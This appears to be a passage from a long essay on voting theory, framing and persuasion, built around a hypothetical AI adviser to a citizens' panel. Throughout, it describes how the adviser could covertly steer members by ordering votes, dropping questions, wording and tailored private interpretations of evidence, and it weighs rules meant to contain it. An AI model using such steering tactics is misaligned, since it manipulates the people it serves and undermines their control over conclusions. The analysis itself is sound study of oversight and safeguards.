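If Gold and List are right, framing works by changing the order in which a reader thinks of the relevant considerations. So even if the organisers draw the order of sessions by lot, the adviser's wording may still determine which considerations each member thinks of first.

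The kind of answer people are asked for can affect their conclusions, as can the wording of the options. Gold and List describe an experiment on choosing between two candidates for an engineering job, one with more technical knowledge and the other better at human relations. When participants simply chose, 65 per cent picked the candidate with more technical knowledge. Other participants filled in a missing score to make the two candidates equally good, and their answers implied that only 34 per cent would have rated the more technical candidate higher. An adviser to a panel could similarly ask members which plan they prefer, or ask how much extra protection would make up for a plan's extra cost.

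The account does not fully explain when a presentation leads people to take a particular path, and Gold and List say this needs more research. There may be many paths that no wording would lead anyone to take, and if so, an adviser has less power than the logic allows. For gambles, they cite evidence that people look at different information when setting a price than when choosing. For the disease problem, they suggest that the two paths are plausible, but they did not measure what participants thought about first.

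Their model also has no degrees of belief, so it cannot explain why 72 per cent chose the sure option rather than 55 or 95. Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory offers a different explanation of the choices: people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and they avoid risks when they expect gains but seek them when they expect losses. "Saved" makes the outcomes look like gains, and "die" makes them look like losses.

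The difference between these explanations matters for a panel because showing members both principles at once might help if framing effects come from conflicts that people have not noticed. But Gold and List cite research in which some people kept their inconsistent choices after the experimenters pointed out the inconsistency. Only experiments can settle how large framing effects are in moral judgment and whether reflection reduces them.

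### Leaving a question off the list

An adviser that cannot change the order might still change which questions the panel votes on. Dietrich (2016), in *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, imagines a central bank whose board would vote down the claim that prices will rise. The chair, who wants the board to conclude that they will, replaces that question with two others, whether the economy will grow and whether growth would bring inflation. A different majority says yes to each, and the two answers together imply that prices will rise.

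The votes follow the same pattern as those on P and R. The panel's adviser could leave R off the list, let P and the conditional pass, and write in the summary that large sacrifices follow. The summary would be logically correct, although two out of three members reject R.

Dietrich asked which voting rules would resist this. He considered groups of at least three people who may hold any complete and consistent views, and he required the group's own answers to be complete and consistent too. He then added three demands:

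- The group's verdict on a proposition must stay the same when the agenda setter adds or removes other propositions.
- No choice of list may reverse anything that all members accept, even if it only follows from their answers and nobody has put it to a vote.
- If all members give identical answers to every question, the group must give those answers.

For almost every list of questions, the only rules that meet all these demands are dictatorships, in which one member's answers always become the group's. The exceptions are lists of at most two questions and nested lists, in which the propositions form a chain and each implies the next, such as "people today should give up at most 1 per cent of their income", "at most 2 per cent", and so on. The list of P, the conditional and R is neither short enough nor nested.

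The demand about things that all members accept is strong, but a rule that meets only the other two demands shows why Dietrich might want it. Suppose the panel accepts P only if everyone does, accepts R if anyone does, and accepts the conditional unless everyone rejects it. These verdicts never contradict one another, and no one is a dictator. Adding or removing questions cannot change a verdict, because each depends only on the votes for its own proposition. But as a panel, Dora, Emil and Faye would conclude that future people do not count equally and that people today must make large sacrifices anyway. None of them believes this, and the rule has overridden their shared view that R is true only if P is.

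One could also demand that the list never change any verdict that the group's answers imply, whether or not the members agree about it. If the list has two or more questions, the only rules that meet this demand are dictatorships and rules that give the same answers whatever the members think.

Dietrich's theorem shows that manipulation is possible for some combinations of views, but not how common those combinations are. He assumes that the agenda setter may put any single question to the group on its own. Organisers who could foresee every question could remove that freedom by approving the full list of propositions in advance. He also assumes that members' opinions do not depend on what is on the list. If the list affects which considerations come to mind, as Gold and List's account would suggest, the adviser has another source of power that the theorem does not cover.

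### New interpretations of old evidence

Members of a panel must also decide what their evidence means. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) studies a persuader who offers only an interpretation of the known facts, without adding or hiding data. An interpretation here is a claim about how likely those facts would be if one thing or another were true. Such a claim has content that a listener can examine, so offering it falls somewhere between framing and ordinary persuasion.

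The listener begins with a prior, meaning her degree of belief before she considers the data, and with a default interpretation of her own. She adopts the persuader's interpretation if it makes the known data at least as probable as her own does. This limits what the persuader can achieve. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that her final belief in any possibility cannot exceed

prior belief in that possibility ÷ probability of the data under her default interpretation.

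The bound follows from Bayes' rule. Her new belief in a possibility equals her prior times the probability of the data if that possibility were true, divided by the overall probability of the data, with both probabilities taken from the new interpretation. The first probability is at most 1. The second is at least the probability of the data under her default, because otherwise she would have kept her default.

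Suppose a panel member gives a 30 per cent chance that a restored wetland will last a century. The evidence pack shows that it thrived in its first ten years. On her interpretation, a wetland that will last has an 80 per cent chance of thriving early, and one that won't has a 40 per cent chance. The overall probability of thriving early is then 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4, or 52 per cent, and her belief that the wetland will last rises to 0.24 ÷ 0.52, or about 46 per cent.

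The adviser's aim is to make her as confident as possible that the wetland will last. If it claims that only lasting wetlands ever thrive early, the data have a probability of 30 per cent, and she finds her own interpretation more convincing. It does better to tell her that lasting wetlands always thrive early and that others do so about 31 per cent of the time. This makes the data as probable as her own interpretation did, so she may accept it, and her belief that the wetland will last rises to 0.30 ÷ 0.52, about 58 per cent. No interpretation that she would accept can raise it further. But the adviser has moved her from thinking that the wetland will probably fail to thinking that it will probably last, using only evidence that she already had.

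The bound protects her much less in the other direction. She began with a 70 per cent belief that the wetland would not last, and 0.70 ÷ 0.52 is more than 1, so the bound effectively places no limit on how far that belief can rise. The adviser could claim that lasting wetlands grow slowly and never thrive early, while three quarters of those that do not last thrive early. This explanation fits the data slightly better than her own, and it would convince her that the wetland will not last. Her only defence would be to refuse to consider such explanations.

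More evidence can make listeners easier to persuade. In one of Schwartzstein and Sunderam's examples, an entrepreneur has had two failures followed by three successes. An investor who thinks all five companies had the same underlying chance of success gives the next one a 57 per cent chance. The persuader says that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count, and the estimate rises to 80 per cent. The record has a probability of 1.7 per cent under the investor's interpretation and 8.3 per cent under the persuader's, so the investor switches, even though the example assumes that the original interpretation is true. If the investor were willing to consider any interpretation, the persuader could raise the estimate to 99 per cent. A long and varied record is improbable under almost any simple interpretation, so another interpretation can fit it better.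 Evidence with only one possible interpretation does constrain the persuader, but much of a panel's evidence pack is probably open to more than one.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam also find that a persuader with several listeners does better by sending each a private message suited to her prior and her default interpretation. The panel's adviser could do this because it answers members' questions individually. Bringing in a rival persuader would not necessarily lead members to the truth. Competing persuaders each try to offer the interpretation that best fits the known facts, and an interpretation under which those facts were bound to happen gives listeners no reason to change their minds. Competition therefore tends to bring people back towards what they believed before they saw the evidence.

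A persuader's interpretation can help listeners as well as mislead them. In their *Online Appendix*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam split the effect of persuasion into the benefit of moving from the listener's own interpretation to the true one and the further effect of moving from the true one to the persuader's. A member who misreads a table of extinction rates is better off with an adviser that explains it correctly.

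In the model, listeners do not think of new interpretations themselves, ignore the persuader's motives, and make no allowance for the persuader having seen the data before choosing a story. Schwartzstein and Sunderam report that their main results hold qualitatively when listeners are more suspicious. The assumption about priors matters more, because a persuader who could also set the listener's prior could make her believe anything. Producing a convincing interpretation also takes effort. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, a 2024 paper on computational complexity, treats the computing resources, natural or artificial, needed to generate persuasive messages as a main part of the difficulty of persuasion. An AI adviser could probably supply those resources more easily than a panel member checking its work.

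The bound is easiest to apply to factual questions, such as whether a wetland will last. It is harder to apply to a moral principle, such as that future people count equally, because it is less clear how probable the principle would make any body of evidence. But moral arguments usually have factual premises, and a panel may vote on those first. If the adviser's interpretation raises enough members' confidence in such a premise from 46 to 58 per cent, the premise may win a majority. Under the rule that earlier decisions bind later ones, the panel must then accept whatever moral conclusion follows from it.

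## The view that voting and discussion rules can contain an agenda setter

The results on agenda power show what an adviser could do to some possible group, but not that real groups often hold the opinions such an adviser needs, or that a few more rules would fail to stop it. In *Democracy Defended*, the political scientist Gerry Mackie argues that majority cycles and agenda control are too rare, too harmless and too easy to remedy to count against democracy. If he is right, the organisers of the panel on future generations can contain the adviser by choosing their voting and discussion rules carefully.

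### How often majorities run in a circle

An adviser that can only reorder one-to-one votes among sincere voters can change the outcome only when majority preferences form a cycle. Three people can rank three options in 216 combinations, and 12 of these produce a cycle. If every ranking were equally likely, a group of three would have a cycle about 6 per cent of the time, and a very large group about 9 per cent.

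Real electorates seem to have far fewer cycles. Barbaro and Kurella, in *On the Prevalence of Condorcet's Paradox*, examined 253 electoral polls from 59 countries and found a cycle in only one. One likely reason is that many voters see the parties on a scale from left to right and prefer those nearest to themselves, rather than ranking them at random.

Smaller bodies have a less reassuring record. Researchers found two voting cycles, and possibly a third, in ten Finnish presidential elections decided by an electoral college. A panel of sixty is closer in size to an electoral college than to a nation, although citizens chosen by lot may not form party blocs.

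Much of the older evidence for cycles came from William Riker, who used historical cases to argue that majority decisions are often arbitrary. Mackie re-examined these cases, including several votes in the US Congress and Abraham Lincoln's election as president in 1860, and rejected almost all of them. Riker's cycle in the 1860 election requires that, of two losing candidates, a majority preferred John Bell to Stephen Douglas. The ballots recorded only first choices, and Saunders (2005) notes that Riker assumed Lincoln's voters ranked Bell above Douglas. If most of them preferred Douglas, the cycle disappears.

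Mackie's challenge leaves Riker with little proof that cycles shaped American history. Proving that they did not is harder, because nobody can recover the voters' full rankings. Parties in an election do not choose their platforms to create a cycle, but if the panel's adviser can group measures into packages, it could look for packages that do.

An agenda setter can also sometimes steer the outcome without a cycle. In the earlier example of the small budget, the adviser got a Condorcet winner eliminated by having the panel vote between sets of options. The organisers can prevent this by requiring one-to-one votes between all the options, which a Condorcet winner cannot lose.

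### How far from the centre an agenda can go

When there is no Condorcet winner, McKelvey's theorem says that a chain of majority votes can lead anywhere. Feld and colleagues asked how long the chain would have to be. They used the yolk, which is the smallest circle that touches every median line. A median line has no more than half of the members' favourites on either side of it. The yolk's centre marks the middle of the group's opinions. If the radius is zero, no option can beat the centre, and a larger radius gives the agenda setter more room to steer the outcome.

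Ruth, Omar and Ines most preferred (30, 20), (20, 30) and (20, 20), where each pair gives the millions for survival and for nature. Their yolk is centred near (22.9, 22.9), with a radius of about 2.9. The compromise they started from, (23, 23), was almost exactly at that centre.

One vote can move a group at most two yolk radii further from the yolk's centre. A new proposal wins only if most favourites lie on its side of the line midway between it and the old one. If the new proposal is more than two radii further out than the old one, that line misses the yolk, and most favourites lie on the old proposal's side. Three votes could therefore have taken the panel at most 17.7 from the centre, and they took it 13.6, to (10, 27).

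A group of three has an unusually large yolk compared with the spread of its members' opinions. Feld and colleagues expect the yolk to be small in most groups and probably to shrink as members join. If the yolk's radius were 0.5 instead of 2.9, reaching the same outcome from the same starting point would take at least 14 votes, and the proposals would swing ever more widely from one side to the other, which members would probably notice.

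Limiting how far each proposal may be from the last one makes it even harder to move outward. In one of their examples, the yolk has a radius of 1 and each proposal must be within 6 of the last. From a point 2 away from the centre, the setter can move the outcome 2 further out in a single vote, but from a point 30 away, the setter can move it only 0.2 further.

Voters who look ahead face less danger when the setter announces the agenda in advance. Shepsle and Weingast found that the result must then be an option that the default does not cover, meaning one that beats the default or beats another option that beats the default. The options that nothing covers, called the uncovered set, all lie within four radii of the centre. With an announced series of amendments, the adviser could move Ruth, Omar and Ines from (23, 23) to a point at most 11.8 from the centre, so it could not move them to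 (10, 27). Feld and colleagues add that several kinds of competition between proposers also lead to the uncovered set. But the limit does not apply to a setter who chooses each proposal after the previous vote, the case in which Ali and colleagues showed that foresight can fail.

None of this stops an adviser with moderate aims, because an agenda setter can move a group in at most two votes to any point closer to the centre than its current position. A small yolk protects the panel against an extreme conclusion, but the adviser can still choose among the central ones.

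### Putting the default last and opening the list

A simple rule limits an adviser who sets the agenda as it goes. Anglo-American parliamentary procedure normally puts the default to the vote last, so any proposal that survives the earlier votes must still beat it. In the four-draft example, only y beats the default, z. Anna, Ben and Carla could no longer end up with w, which all three like less than z, because w would lose the final vote. The adviser could get y at best, however many votes it held before the final one. The rule works only if someone other than the adviser chooses the default, and the panel's organisers had left that choice open.

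The rules could also let members restore options that the adviser has left off the agenda. Suppose survival is the panel's default first duty, and the adviser offers only wealth as an alternative. Omar and Ines prefer wealth, so it wins. Under this rule, Ruth, who likes wealth least, can have nature added to the agenda. If the panel first votes between nature and wealth, then between the winner and survival, nature beats wealth but loses to survival, Ruth's favourite.

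*Equilibrium Agenda Formation* (Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton, 2001) studies what happens when anyone may add any option to the agenda and everyone foresees what others will add. If the voting rule always picks from the top cycle of the options on the agenda, the result will lie in the top cycle of all possible options. A Condorcet winner will therefore win if there is one.

Ruth's amendment also shows that a right to add options can be used to steer. Dutta and colleagues mention a possible case from the US Congress in the 1950s, when Adam Clayton Powell moved to amend a bill to give federal money to local schools so that segregated schools would get none. On some accounts, the amendment won support both from members who opposed segregation and from others who expected it to defeat the bill. Mackie disputes the usual reading of this case too. For the panel, the right to add options mainly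 spreads the adviser's power among members, who at least have votes and can answer one another.

### Dividing the question

In 1979, Shepsle argued that institutions can avoid endless cycles by dividing work among committees, giving each its own jurisdiction, and limiting how the parent body may amend what a committee sends it. Together with members' preferences, these arrangements can produce a stable outcome, which he called a structure-induced equilibrium.

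The simplest rule is to vote on one dimension at a time. The three members' favourite survival budgets are 30, 20 and 20, and their favourite nature budgets are 20, 30 and 20. The middle favourite wins each vote, so the panel adopts (20, 20), whichever budget it votes on first. After that, no change to a single budget can win a majority. Ruth and Omar would both prefer (25, 25), but under this rule they cannot propose changing both budgets together.

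This works because each member's favourite for one budget does not depend on the size of the other. If Ruth wanted to protect nature only when the survival budget was small, the order could matter again.

The adviser may still have power if it can divide the question differently. Suppose it first asks the panel how much to spend in total, and then how much more to spend on survival than on nature. The members' favourite totals are 50, 50 and 40, so the panel chooses 50. Their favourite differences are 10, −10 and 0, so it chooses 0. The panel now adopts (25, 25) and spends a quarter more than before, although its members and their preferences are the same.

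Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi (2019), in *Voting on multiple issues*, compared divisions of this kind. Their main example is the US Congress, which used to vote on spending requests one by one and in 1974 switched to setting the total first. They found that such a change can make the budget larger or smaller, depending on how preferences are distributed, although many people had expected the 1974 change to reduce deficits. They looked for the division that would serve voters best on average, and noted that one could use the same method to find the best division for an agenda setter.

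The yolk also limits this power. When two dimensions are at right angles, as they are here, the result lies where two median lines cross. Both lines touch the yolk, so the crossing point is at most about 1.4 radii from the centre. Redividing the two budgets can therefore produce only fairly central results. But if the panel's opinions are far apart, those results may still differ greatly, and someone has to choose the division. A stable outcome can also leave a chair in control. Fain's *The Existence of Institutional Equilibria and the Possibility of Manipulation* showed that stable outcomes exist even when committee chairs choose the line on which the result must lie.

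### Requiring more than a majority

The panel could instead demand a larger majority to replace one option with another. Greenberg (1979), in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives*, worked out how large it must be. If *n* people choose among *T* options, they can be sure of having an option that no sufficiently large group wants to replace if and only if replacing it takes

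more than *n* × (*T* − 1) ÷ *T* votes.

For sixty citizens, that means 41 votes with three options, 46 with four and 55 with ten.

The four-option case shows why. In a cycle of four drafts, every citizen must oppose at least one step, because nobody's own ranking runs in a circle. The four votes therefore have at least 60 noes in total, so at least one vote has 15 or more. A rule that requires 46 yes votes allows at most 14 noes, so at least one step fails and the cycle can't be completed.

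Requiring 45 of 60 votes would not prevent cycles. Suppose four blocs of fifteen rank drafts a, b, c and d as abcd, bcda, cdab and dabc. Then a beats b, b beats c, c beats d, and d beats a, each by 45 to 15. *How likely are Condorcet cycles in supermajorities?* (MacIver, 2017) uses this pattern to show that any fixed supermajority short of unanimity can allow cycles if the list of options is long enough.

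Greenberg also proved a version for options spread over *m* dimensions, in which replacing an option takes more than *m* ÷ (*m* + 1) of the votes. He assumed that preferences are continuous and convex, which roughly means that a compromise between two options is never worse than both. Replacing an option would take 41 of the sixty votes with two budgets and 55 with ten.

Caplin and Nalebuff (1988), in *On 64%-Majority Rule*, showed that a group whose members have similar enough attitudes needs much less. Suppose people prefer options closer to their own favourites, and those favourites are spread evenly over a region with no holes or dents. The average of all the favourites is then safe under a majority of

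1 − (*m* ÷ (*m* + 1))^*m*.

The required majority is 50 per cent in one dimension, 56 per cent in two and 58 per cent in three. It never exceeds about 63.2 per cent, however many dimensions there are, and Caplin and Nalebuff round this limit up to 64.

In two dimensions, the worst case is a triangle. A challenger to the average must win over people on one side of a line that does not pass through the average. A line through the average, parallel to one side of the triangle, cuts off a smaller triangle containing 4/9 of the people and leaves 5/9 on the other side. No challenger can win over more than 5/9 of the people, or about 56 per cent.

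The 64 per cent limit also holds for many uneven distributions, provided that opinion has a single broad peak and thins out quickly enough away from it. It can fail when people form separate camps. If Ruth, Omar and Ines each stand for a bloc of twenty citizens, the average of their favourites is (23.3, 23.3), but 40 of the 60 citizens prefer (23, 18) to it. That is 67 per cent, enough to overturn the average under a 64 per cent rule. Moral disagreement may well divide a panel into camps like these.

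Any such rule favours the default. If replacing it takes 41 votes, twenty citizens can keep a text that the other forty dislike. An adviser that drafts the default may gain more from this rule than it loses by no longer being able to exploit voting cycles. Having no default causes a different problem. *Repeated Voting with Complete Information* (Kwiek 2012) models a committee that keeps voting between two options until one gets enough votes, and whose members are worse off the longer this takes. In the model, requiring more than a simple majority shifts power from the middle voter to more extreme ones.

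High thresholds may be unnecessary if opinions on many issues reflect only one or two underlying disagreements. Crès and Ünver (2005) modelled candidates whose positions on many issues followed from a few ideological dimensions. Even with preferences that would otherwise require a very large supermajority, a simple majority was almost certain to be enough when there were many issues.

### Agreeing on what the question is about

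Discussion might bring a group closer to that condition. David Miller suggested in 1992 that it could reduce cycles, and John Dryzek and Christian List developed the idea in 2003. People who still disagree about the answer may come to agree on what the question is about, which List calls meta-agreement. The argument is that members agree on which dimension matters and where the options lie along it, and each then prefers options closer to their own favourite. This makes their preferences single-peaked, so the middle member's favourite beats every other option.

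Some field evidence supports this. List, Luskin and colleagues, in *Deliberation, single-peakedness, and the possibility of meaningful democracy*, found that preferences moved closer to single-peakedness during deliberative polls. The mechanism is less certain. Ottonelli and Porello (2012), in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, question whether meta-agreement is as modest a requirement as it seems. For instance, two people can agree that a decision is about justice without agreeing on which option is most just.

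Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, tested the idea with computer simulations. Discussion tended to bring preferences closer to a "single-plateaued" pattern, in which a person may have several equally good favourites next to one another. This pattern prevents incoherent group preferences when people can rank options as equal, but meta-agreement does not guarantee the pattern. When the simulated participants were strongly biased towards their own opinions, discussion tended to create incoherent group preferences where there had been none, whether or not the participants had reached a meta-agreement. People may hold moral convictions with this sort of bias, although the simulations cannot show how strong it is on a real panel.

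Suppose the discussion succeeds and the panel agrees on a dimension that the adviser proposed. Ruth, Omar and Ines began with a cycle over the first duty to future generations. Each question below suggests a different order for the three options. Two members' rankings already fit each order, and the other member only has to swap their second and third choices.

| The panel agrees that it is deciding | Order of the options | Who changes their ranking | Winner |
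|---|---|---|---|
| how much economic growth to pursue | nature, survival, wealth | Omar | survival |
| how far ahead to look | wealth, nature, survival | Ines | nature |
| how far to put human beings first | nature, wealth, survival | Ruth | wealth |

The option in the middle wins every time. Discussion has removed the cycle, so the adviser can no longer change the result by reordering the votes. But it can still get any of the three conclusions if the members accept whichever question it suggests, for example in its summaries.

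Agreement protects the panel better if it comes from the members, or if the options fit only one dimension well. The organisers could also choose the dimension in advance, but then they would be making the choice they had feared to leave to the adviser. The members might object to a badly chosen dimension. Omar, for example, may insist that the decision is not about growth at all. The adviser's power here depends on how readily people adopt someone else's terms for describing a moral problem.

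### Linked questions

Most of these protections concern rival options, such as budgets or drafts, and some of them fail when one answer logically constrains another. Taking one dimension at a time gave the panel a stable pair of budgets because any survival budget could go with any nature budget. The same approach produced the contradiction when the panel voted separately on P, the conditional and R. Supermajorities can leave the questions undecided and still allow order to matter, as List pointed out.

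Nehring, Pivato and Puppe (2011), in *The Condorcet set*, found a limit on the adviser that does apply to linked questions. Some order of majority votes can produce a consistent set of answers if and only if no other consistent set agrees with the majority on all the same questions and at least one more. Majorities of Dora, Emil and Faye accept P, accept the conditional and reject R. If the conditional is false only when P is true and R is false, there are four consistent sets of answers. The adviser cannot get the panel to reject P and accept both the conditional and R, because accepting all three would agree with the majority on one more question. The other three sets are the ones the different orders produced earlier, and each question is answered yes in at least one of them and no in at least one other.

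How much an adviser can influence the outcome depends on how the questions are related. Nehring and colleagues found a counterpart to McKelvey's theorem for some kinds of problem, including ranking options and sorting things into categories. In these problems, even a slight inconsistency in the majority's views can make every answer depend on the order of the questions. Majority views can also be inconsistent when a group chooses a committee or divides a fixed sum, but a slight inconsistency there need not affect every question.

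The safest case is a nested list, such as the earlier questions about what share of their income people should give up. In one example from Nehring and colleagues, 20 per cent of people want no inheritance tax, 35 per cent want a rate of 10 per cent, and 45 per cent want 50 per cent. A majority favours at least 10 per cent and a majority opposes 50 per cent, so the result is 10 per cent whatever the order of the questions. The panel could not easily settle P, the conditional and R in this way, because they do not form a single scale.

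## The view that some conclusions must be bound as well as the procedure

Voting and discussion rules leave some steering possible, so defenders of the third view would also limit the conclusions themselves. The group can rule out certain results, require more votes for anything it could never undo, or make every conclusion provisional. The adviser may still steer the group, but only among results the group has decided in advance to risk.

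The usual model is Ulysses, who wanted to hear the sirens' song without swimming to his death. He ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and to ignore him if he begged for release. The social theorist Jon Elster built an account of self-binding on this story. On his definition, which Verbeek (2007) sets out, a person commits herself when she acts now to remove some of the options she would otherwise have later. The political version is much older. Elster (2000), in *Ulysses Unbound*, quotes Spinoza's argument that ministers obey their king when they refuse an order that breaks his own permanent laws, just as the crew obeyed Ulysses by leaving him tied up.

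Writers on the Long Reflection want humanity to keep its options open, which means restricting some of them. In *The Precipice*, Ord says one might want to rule out an option such as deliberate extinction because it would remove all the others. He prefers requiring a delay or a large supermajority to a ban, in case people one day find good reasons for choosing extinction. MacAskill's list of helpful conditions in Forethought's *Viatopia* has a similar tension, since he wants many different futures to stay possible but also wants the structures that ensure this to be hard to overturn. Neither was writing about an adviser that steers by order and wording, but a limit on results is attractive here because it can be set without working out how the adviser would reach them.

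### Ruling results out

Anna, Ben and Carla all ranked draft w below the default, z, yet an adviser that chose each proposal after the previous vote could get them to adopt w. If the organisers strike w from the list, an adviser that chooses the order of the votes can still get any of the other three drafts adopted when everyone votes sincerely, because x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x.

Members who look ahead do only a little better. With two votes to hold, the adviser first proposes y against z. If y passes, x will beat it in the second vote. If y fails, the adviser will propose y again, and it will beat z. Two of the three members prefer x to y, so they pass y in the first vote and the panel ends with x. With the ban, the panel avoids a draft that everyone liked less than the default, and the adviser gets an outcome one place lower in its ranking.

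Banning y would have worked much better, because z beats both w and x and would then win whatever the order. But y is Carla's favourite, and nobody has a special reason to fear it. The organisers would need to know the members' rankings to see that banning y would stop the adviser from steering the result, and banning a harmless draft for that purpose would be a way of choosing z.

When questions are linked, banning a conclusion can still leave the adviser in control of the panel's reasons. Suppose the organisers forbid Dora, Emil and Faye's panel to conclude that people today must make large sacrifices, and earlier decisions bind later ones. If the adviser first asks whether future people count equally (P), the panel accepts that they do and then has to deny that this requires large sacrifices. If the adviser first asks whether counting them equally would require large sacrifices, the panel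 accepts that it would and then has to deny that future people count equally. Both reports respect the ban, but they would probably lead to different answers on the next question about future people.

Someone also has to decide what a ban covers. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests several limits on claiming resources in space, including a legal clause that would allow travel beyond the solar system only with international agreement, or only for verified scientific purposes. A probe that surveys a distant planet for minerals might count as science or as the start of a claim, and an adviser summarizing the case can stress either interpretation.

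### More votes for what nobody can undo

Suppose the panel decides most things by simple majority but needs 46 of its 60 votes for anything irreversible. If every vote in a majority cycle splits 40 to 20, the adviser could not use the cycle to get an irreversible result, whatever order it put the votes in.

The same rule makes it easier to steer the panel towards keeping things as they are. If 50 members support an irreversible step, an adviser would have to change 20 of their votes to block it under simple majority rule. Under the higher threshold it would have to change only 5, and a small framing effect might be enough to do that.

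Doing nothing can be irreversible too. If the panel is deciding whether to pay to save a species that will otherwise die out, requiring 46 votes to act makes extinction more likely. The organisers could require 46 votes for every irreversible result, including the default, but they would then need another rule for when neither side gets 46. The adviser could also influence the vote by describing either the payment as a change to the budget or the extinction as a change to the world.

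A threshold for single decisions may also miss a series of small ones. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* describes a world government that secures its power for ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, and then another forty. An adviser could similarly divide an irreversible plan into steps that each look reversible and need only 31 votes. MacAskill, in a passage quoted in Robin Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, treats the need to keep options open as a reason to prevent small lock-ins as well as large ones.

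The threshold may come too late for the Long Reflection. Critics whose argument appears in *Long reflection*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, say that removing nearly all existential risk would require irreversible decisions about space settlement, global governance and cognitive enhancement. People were supposed to reflect before making those decisions. A high threshold could block these decisions and leave humanity in danger, while a low one would allow them before the reflection had begun.

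### Making conclusions provisional

The Forethought essay on improving the future proposes that major new laws and institutions should lapse unless people reauthorise them after a set period, such as twenty years. In support, it quotes Thomas Jefferson, who wrote to James Madison that every constitution and every law naturally expires after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. The essay's main precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Intelsat began under interim agreements. Negotiations on permanent agreements started five years later, and the permanent agreements took effect four years after that. The temporary terms helped to persuade countries other than the United States to join.

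Provisional conclusions limit what an adviser can do. A group that can always revise what it has adopted has no known last round, so the adviser has no final offer to exploit. *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* describes an imagined global convention that has a month to write a constitution and adopts a temporary one, to be renegotiated after a year. The delegates could repeat this for as long as they needed.

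A rule that members may reopen at any time stands until a majority replaces it, whereas a rule that expires lapses unless a majority renews it. An adviser that wants to get rid of an expiring rule therefore only has to prevent a majority from forming, and it knows years ahead when to try. The right to reopen must also belong to the members, because an adviser that held it alone could reopen only the votes it had lost. Reopening a decision can't bring back an extinct species, so a panel would still need a threshold or a delay for irreversible acts.

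### Whether a group can be like Ulysses

Elster came to doubt that constitutions are mainly a form of self-binding. In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound*, he credits his change of mind largely to the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who remarked that people in politics only try to bind others, never themselves. Elster finds this too stark, but closer to the truth than his earlier view. He adds that Ulysses also put wax in the rowers' ears. On the panel, the members who vote to ban a conclusion will mostly already reject it, and the ban will bind those who might come to accept it.

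Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asked how a constitution can rest on the people's consent and also pre-empt their later consent. Kis (2009), in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, explains that Holmes's main point was that people cannot decide anything together while they are always disputing how to decide. Founders who entrench a procedure therefore make later decisions possible.

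The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, whose objections Kis sets out, replied that Ulysses excluded one result, whereas a group that settles on a procedure accepts any result the procedure allows. Ulysses had a good reason to exclude it, because he knew that his judgment would be sound before the song and unsound during it. Waldron argued that a community divided by honest disagreement has no such reason. If 41 citizens ban a conclusion in the first week and 41 favour it in the fourth, opinion has changed, but there is no reason to treat the first majority's judgment as the panel's true view and the second's as impaired.

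The panel's own vote for the ban is a weak defense of it. Waldron objects to constitutional binding on the grounds that people can vote for undemocratic policies without making those policies democratic. *A Twofold Account of the Democratic Status of Constitutional Rights* (González-Ricoy, 2013) defends constitutional binding against this objection, but the objection has some force here.

Waldron's other objection is that the crew had exact orders and needed no judgment, whereas judges who enforce a constitution have to interpret abstract principles. Even the crew's task was harder than it looks. In *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay with the same title as Elster's book, Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. Whoever enforces the panel's ban would have to decide whether a new majority had found a better argument or had merely followed the adviser's agenda.

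Waldron thought a delay would be enough to deal with short-lived panic or temptation, and would leave majority rule intact. A delay would stop the adviser from calling a vote straight after a moving testimony, but a majority cycle would still be there when the delay ended.

Kis accepts that a community differs from a man under a spell, but he thinks it can have another reason to bind itself. Some procedures are more likely than others to reach correct decisions, and people can have evidence of this without agreeing on which decisions are correct. In a vote among millions, for example, each person has little reason to study the question, because one vote will almost never decide it. An elected representative has more time, paid advice and a vote that might decide the outcome. Citizens who know this can reasonably commit themselves to representative government even if they expect to stay rational.

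This reply is useful to defenders of the third view, because an adviser can steer calm people too. They can say the group should set its limits when steering is hard, perhaps before the adviser has joined or learned what the members think. But the kind of commitment Kis defends here excludes whatever decisions a worse procedure would have allowed, without naming them. The reply gives less support to a ban on a named conclusion, because members have to judge the conclusion to decide whether the ban is wise, and they disagree about the conclusion.

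### Choosing what to ban

The group must also decide which limits to adopt, and an adviser could steer that decision. Riker (1980), in *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions*, described institutions as "congealed tastes". People choose rules partly for the results they expect, so if no result is stable under majority voting, the choice of rules may inherit that instability. This is known as the inheritability argument.

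Suppose Ruth, Omar and Ines agree to rule out one of the three candidates for the first duty to future generations and then vote between the other two.

| Ruled out | Remaining vote | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| nature | survival against wealth | wealth |
| wealth | survival against nature | survival |
| survival | nature against wealth | nature |

Each ban leaves a single vote, so the adviser has no order to choose. But members who foresee the results will rank the bans as they rank the duties. Two of the three members would rather rule out wealth than survival, two would rather rule out survival than nature, and two would rather rule out nature than wealth. Their preferences over the bans therefore also form a cycle, and an adviser that orders the votes on the bans can steer the group to any conclusion.

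The argument is weaker when members cannot foresee what a rule will do. If Ruth, Omar and Ines had to choose a voting threshold before they knew what the panel would discuss, they could not tell which result each threshold would produce. Such ignorance does little to protect a ban from the argument, because the result is stated in the ban. Riker himself accepted that institutions have some permanence, and called them "unstable constants".

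Even a limit that everyone has accepted may not last. Shepsle (2016), in *The Rules of the Game*, argues that a group that makes its own rules cannot commit itself to keeping them. The standing rules of the US Senate carry over from one Congress to the next, and ending debate on a change to them requires the votes of two thirds of the senators present and voting. Shepsle imagines a majority leader who announces on the opening day that the Senate is a new body and moves to readopt the old rules without these two provisions. The minority objects, but a simple majority upholds each ruling against it, so the two-thirds requirement no longer applies.

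*Parchment and Politics*, an article in the *Harvard Law Review*, uses the story of Ulysses tied to the mast to raise the question of what could bind a political community. The parliament that convened the panel can bind it by refusing to accept a forbidden conclusion, but humanity as a whole would have no parliament above it.

### When the bound conclusion is wrong

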